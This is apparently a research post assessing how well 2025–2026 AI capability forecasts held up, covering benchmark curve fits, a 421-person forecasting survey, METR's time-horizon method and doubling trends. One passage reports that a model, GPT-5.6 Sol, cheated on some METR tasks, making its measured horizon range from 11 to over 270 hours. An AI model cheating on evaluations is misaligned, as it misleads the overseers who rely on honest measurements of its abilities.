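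The test used 20 models released between May and September 2024, including Llama 3.1 405B, which took more than 400 times as much compute to train as Llama-2 7B. Ruan and colleagues report accurate forecasts on four tasks, two in arithmetic and two in language, where earlier research had described ability as appearing suddenly in larger models. Forecasts from compute alone were worse. On GSM8K, the forecasts were reasonable when models wrote out their working but "a bit off" when they answered directly. The paper shows the errors in charts but doesn't state them in points, so they are hard to compare with the noise.

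Some of these targets were also easy. On three-digit subtraction, the published curve already gives a score of 99.9% for a model as capable as Llama-2 70B, so a much stronger model could hardly beat the forecast. Persian question answering was a harder test, because the curve gives only 16% for the same model.

Noise in the inputs can greatly affect the forecasts from some of these formulas. The subtraction formula gives HumanEval a weight of 20.39. If retraining moved a model's HumanEval score by 1.75 points, as in the experiment by Madaan and colleagues, the subtraction forecast would move by about 9 points at the steepest part of the curve, while the forecast from the word formula would barely change.

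Ruan and colleagues also report good forecasts on GPQA, MATH and BIG-Bench Hard. They chose these three from a new leaderboard after seeing which benchmarks the existing models could handle, and they set a different compute limit for each, so the test was an ordinary backtest.

### What 421 people expected for 2025

AI Digest recruited 421 forecasters, mainly through its newsletter and X. About three quarters said they had some professional or academic experience in AI. The table shows their median forecasts, with the usual standard error for each result. A second starting score, in brackets, includes o3, which OpenAI announced while AI Digest was preparing or running the survey.

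| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Forecast minus result | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 points | 1.8 points |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | −20 points | 6.2 points |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | −12.6 points | 2.3 points |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% | −0.7 points | about 3 points |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.03 | unknown |

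Noise could easily explain the FrontierMath miss and could probably explain the RE-Bench miss. The other three misses are between 3 and 5.4 standard errors, and the standard error is generous because it includes variation from the choice of questions. With the original result of 66.3%, the OSWorld miss would have been 6.3 points, or 2.5 standard errors.

The FrontierMath forecast looks better than it was because it pooled two groups of forecasts whose errors partly offset each other. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast made before o3 was around 30% below the result, and the median made afterwards was around 10% too high. The pooled forecast was very close to the result. o3's score also differed by about 5 points depending on who ran the test, which is seven times the pooled forecast's error.

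Some forecasters assumed that developers would avoid publishing high Cybench scores because such scores would suggest that their models were capable of cyberattacks. Others expected the benchmark's tasks to be hard but didn't extrapolate the existing trend. Retesting would not remove these errors of judgement.

Many forecasters expected a score near 90% on SWE-bench Verified. They argued that reasoning models suit programming tasks, that developers work specifically on this benchmark, and that scores tend to rise quickly once they reach the steep part of an S-shaped curve. Some started from the older score of 55% instead of o3's 71.7%, which should have lowered the median forecast, but the median was still too high. It was only about 2 points closer to the actual score than a forecast of no change from o3 would have been.

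Epoch AI finds the low result puzzling and suggests it might have been chance. That seems unlikely, because the forecast missed by more than three times the 2.2 points of noise estimated earlier for this score. The forecasters may have been wrong only about when models would reach the predicted score, since a model scored 97.0% by September 2026.

Some participants also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. The result fell within 87% of these ranges on SWE-bench Verified, 70% on Cybench, 86% on OSWorld, 77% on FrontierMath and 87% on RE-Bench, an average of 81%. That average is very close to 80%, but five results are limited evidence of good calibration, because hundreds of people forecasting the same score will tend to be right or wrong together. The ranges were also wide. Most of those for Cybench contained the result even though the median forecast missed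 it by 20 points.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

A score on a fixed benchmark can't exceed 100%, but METR's time horizon has no upper limit. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describe how it works. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take people from one second to 30 hours. They paid professionals to attempt most of the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. For some longer tasks they had to rely on estimates. Each AI agent then attempted every task about eight times, and they fitted the curve

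probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's horizon and β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is 50%. Models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks about a fifth as long as h, which implies a β of about 0.86. On that curve, a model has a 20% chance of success on a task five times as long as its horizon.

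METR computes its intervals with a bootstrap over task families, tasks and attempts, and they are wide for single models. On the January 2026 version of the test, which has 228 tasks, METR gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. Its earlier estimate was 289 minutes, with an interval from 110 to 1,268. The intervals are wide mainly because the test has too few long tasks. The newer version has only 31 that take at least 8 hours, and METR measured human times for just five of them.

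The trend is more certain than any single horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's estimate. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240. A reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation, but that a systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

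However, multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard tasks were for 26 AI models and found that difficulty hardly changed as task length rose from 2 to 30 minutes. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A straight trend on a logarithmic scale could bend simply because models have passed the range where longer tasks are barely harder.

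### The early 2025 trend against later models

The table extends the 207-day trend starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and has a horizon of 60 minutes on the newer test. The first three measured horizons are METR's estimates from the same test. The last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

| Model | Released | Trend | Measured | 95% interval | Measured divided by trend |
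|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1.2 hours | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.7 hours | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.5 hours | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.2 hours | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 | 3.8 |

The trend was too low for all four models, and the widening gap suggests that its slope was too shallow. Starting from a single model also adds some error, but that error would make every later forecast wrong by the same factor.

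Measurement became harder after that. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that time horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable on its 228-task test. How METR treats cheating can matter even more. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if METR counted attempts in which the model cheated as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement.

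METR therefore added longer tasks for its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The 207-day trend would have reached 8.4 hours by the date of the update. If a work week is 40 hours, the reported horizon was nearly five times as long, although the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

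### Forecasts for 2026

The scores that Pimpale and colleagues forecast for January 2026 were mostly too low, apart from the one for SWE-bench Verified with a strong scaffold. Time horizons provide a second set of forecasts for 2026, because in January METR published doubling times for three periods. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5 and extending each trend to 20 November 2026 gives very different forecasts:

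| Period used for the trend | Doubling time | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 36 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 89 hours |

The middle forecast is close to 40 hours, but nobody could have known in January which period would work best. All three forecasts are for the date of METR's update, and they would be lower for GPT-6 Astra's earlier release date.

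Cotra's personal forecast on 14 January was a median time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 20th to 80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. By 5 March, after seeing the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra considered this much too low and guessed more than 100 hours. The reported time horizon of a work week is at the top of the original range and well below the revised guess. Neither forecast has a final result, because the year isn't over and METR changed the tasks. Still, the estimate that prompted the revision had an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and a forecaster who reacts strongly to one noisy result can easily overcorrect.

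### Did the S-shaped curve hold?

The S-shaped curve that Ge and colleagues published in February 2026 has its midpoint at 6 June 2025. METR's estimates at the time were 94 minutes for o3, released in April, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. The curve was typically only about 5 minutes off for the models it was fitted to, so its midpoint must be near 100 minutes and its ceiling near 200 minutes, or about 3.3 hours.

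Claude Opus 4.5 was already above that ceiling, with an estimated horizon of 289 minutes on the same version of the test. METR had published this estimate in December 2025, but the model wasn't among the 15 in the fit. The estimate's interval extended down to 110 minutes, so this result alone couldn't rule out the curve. Claude Opus 4.6 was much harder to reconcile with the curve. Even if the newer test raised the ceiling by 55%, as it raised GPT-5's horizon, the ceiling would be 5.2 hours, just below the bottom of Opus 4.6's interval. A horizon of 40 hours would be about 12 times the original ceiling.

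Ge and colleagues also proposed a more complex forecast that multiplies two S-shaped curves, one for a model's basic ability and one for its reasoning. The reasoning curve reaches its midpoint in June 2026, so growth continues for longer. The combined curve stays close to METR's original exponential trend until July 2026, when that trend would be at about 5 hours, and then flattens. If basic ability had nearly stopped improving by then, the ceiling would be roughly 10 hours. The November measurement is far above that ceiling too.

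They had presented both curves as plausible alternatives to exponential growth, not as rigorous forecasts. Their theory allows growth to resume after another breakthrough, so almost any later horizon would be compatible with it. The original exponential trend was also too low, but by less.

### Do the misses share a direction?

If noise were the only source of error, forecasts would be too high about as often as too low. With n independent forecasts, the chance that all miss in the same direction is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ, or one in 16 for five forecasts. The upward bias in record scores could make forecasts look a point or two too low, but not 20 points.

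Four of the five survey forecasts were too low, though one of them missed by only 0.7 points. By chance alone, at least four of five forecasts would miss in the same direction three times in eight, so the count is weak evidence against noise. Of the three misses clearly larger than the noise, two were too low and one was too high. The size of these misses is better evidence against noise than their direction.

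On SWE-bench Verified (with a strong scaffold), Cybench and RE-Bench, Pimpale and colleagues' fitted curves missed in the same directions as the survey forecasts. Since one method used curves and the other used people's judgement, the agreement suggests that the models or benchmarks behaved in a way that neither method predicted. It is weaker evidence than two independent tests would give, because both sets of forecasts were checked against the same scores.

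A benchmark's ceiling also affects whether forecasts turn out too high or too low. If 5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are impossible, a forecast of 88% can be at most 7 points too low but could be much further too high. Cybench and OSWorld started at 35% and 24.5%, which left plenty of room for scores to exceed forecasts. The same overall pace of progress could therefore produce forecasts that were too high on one benchmark and too low on the others.

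Some expectations for mid-2025 were too high. A comment on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) points out that matching *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, required a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025, when the best was about 75%. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) reports having seen reasonable arguments that time horizons might reach 8 hours by then, but METR's first estimate for GPT-5 was 2 hours and 17 minutes.

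By late 2026, some of the same forecasters thought they had been too cautious. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) cite METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They called this "very unexpected" and calculated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Such an acceleration would make forecasts from many different methods too low at once.

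It can't fully explain the gap, because horizons were already twice what the early trend predicted by August 2025. Training models to reason at length is a more likely cause of that first gap. The size of the later acceleration is also uncertain. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

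People may also be more likely to revisit a forecast that has gone badly wrong. Cotra revisited hers ten months before it was due. The survey avoids this problem because it fixed its questions in advance and reported every result, and its large misses were in both directions. The time-horizon misses were all in the same direction, but they come from one series of measurements, so they amount to far fewer independent failures than there are models.
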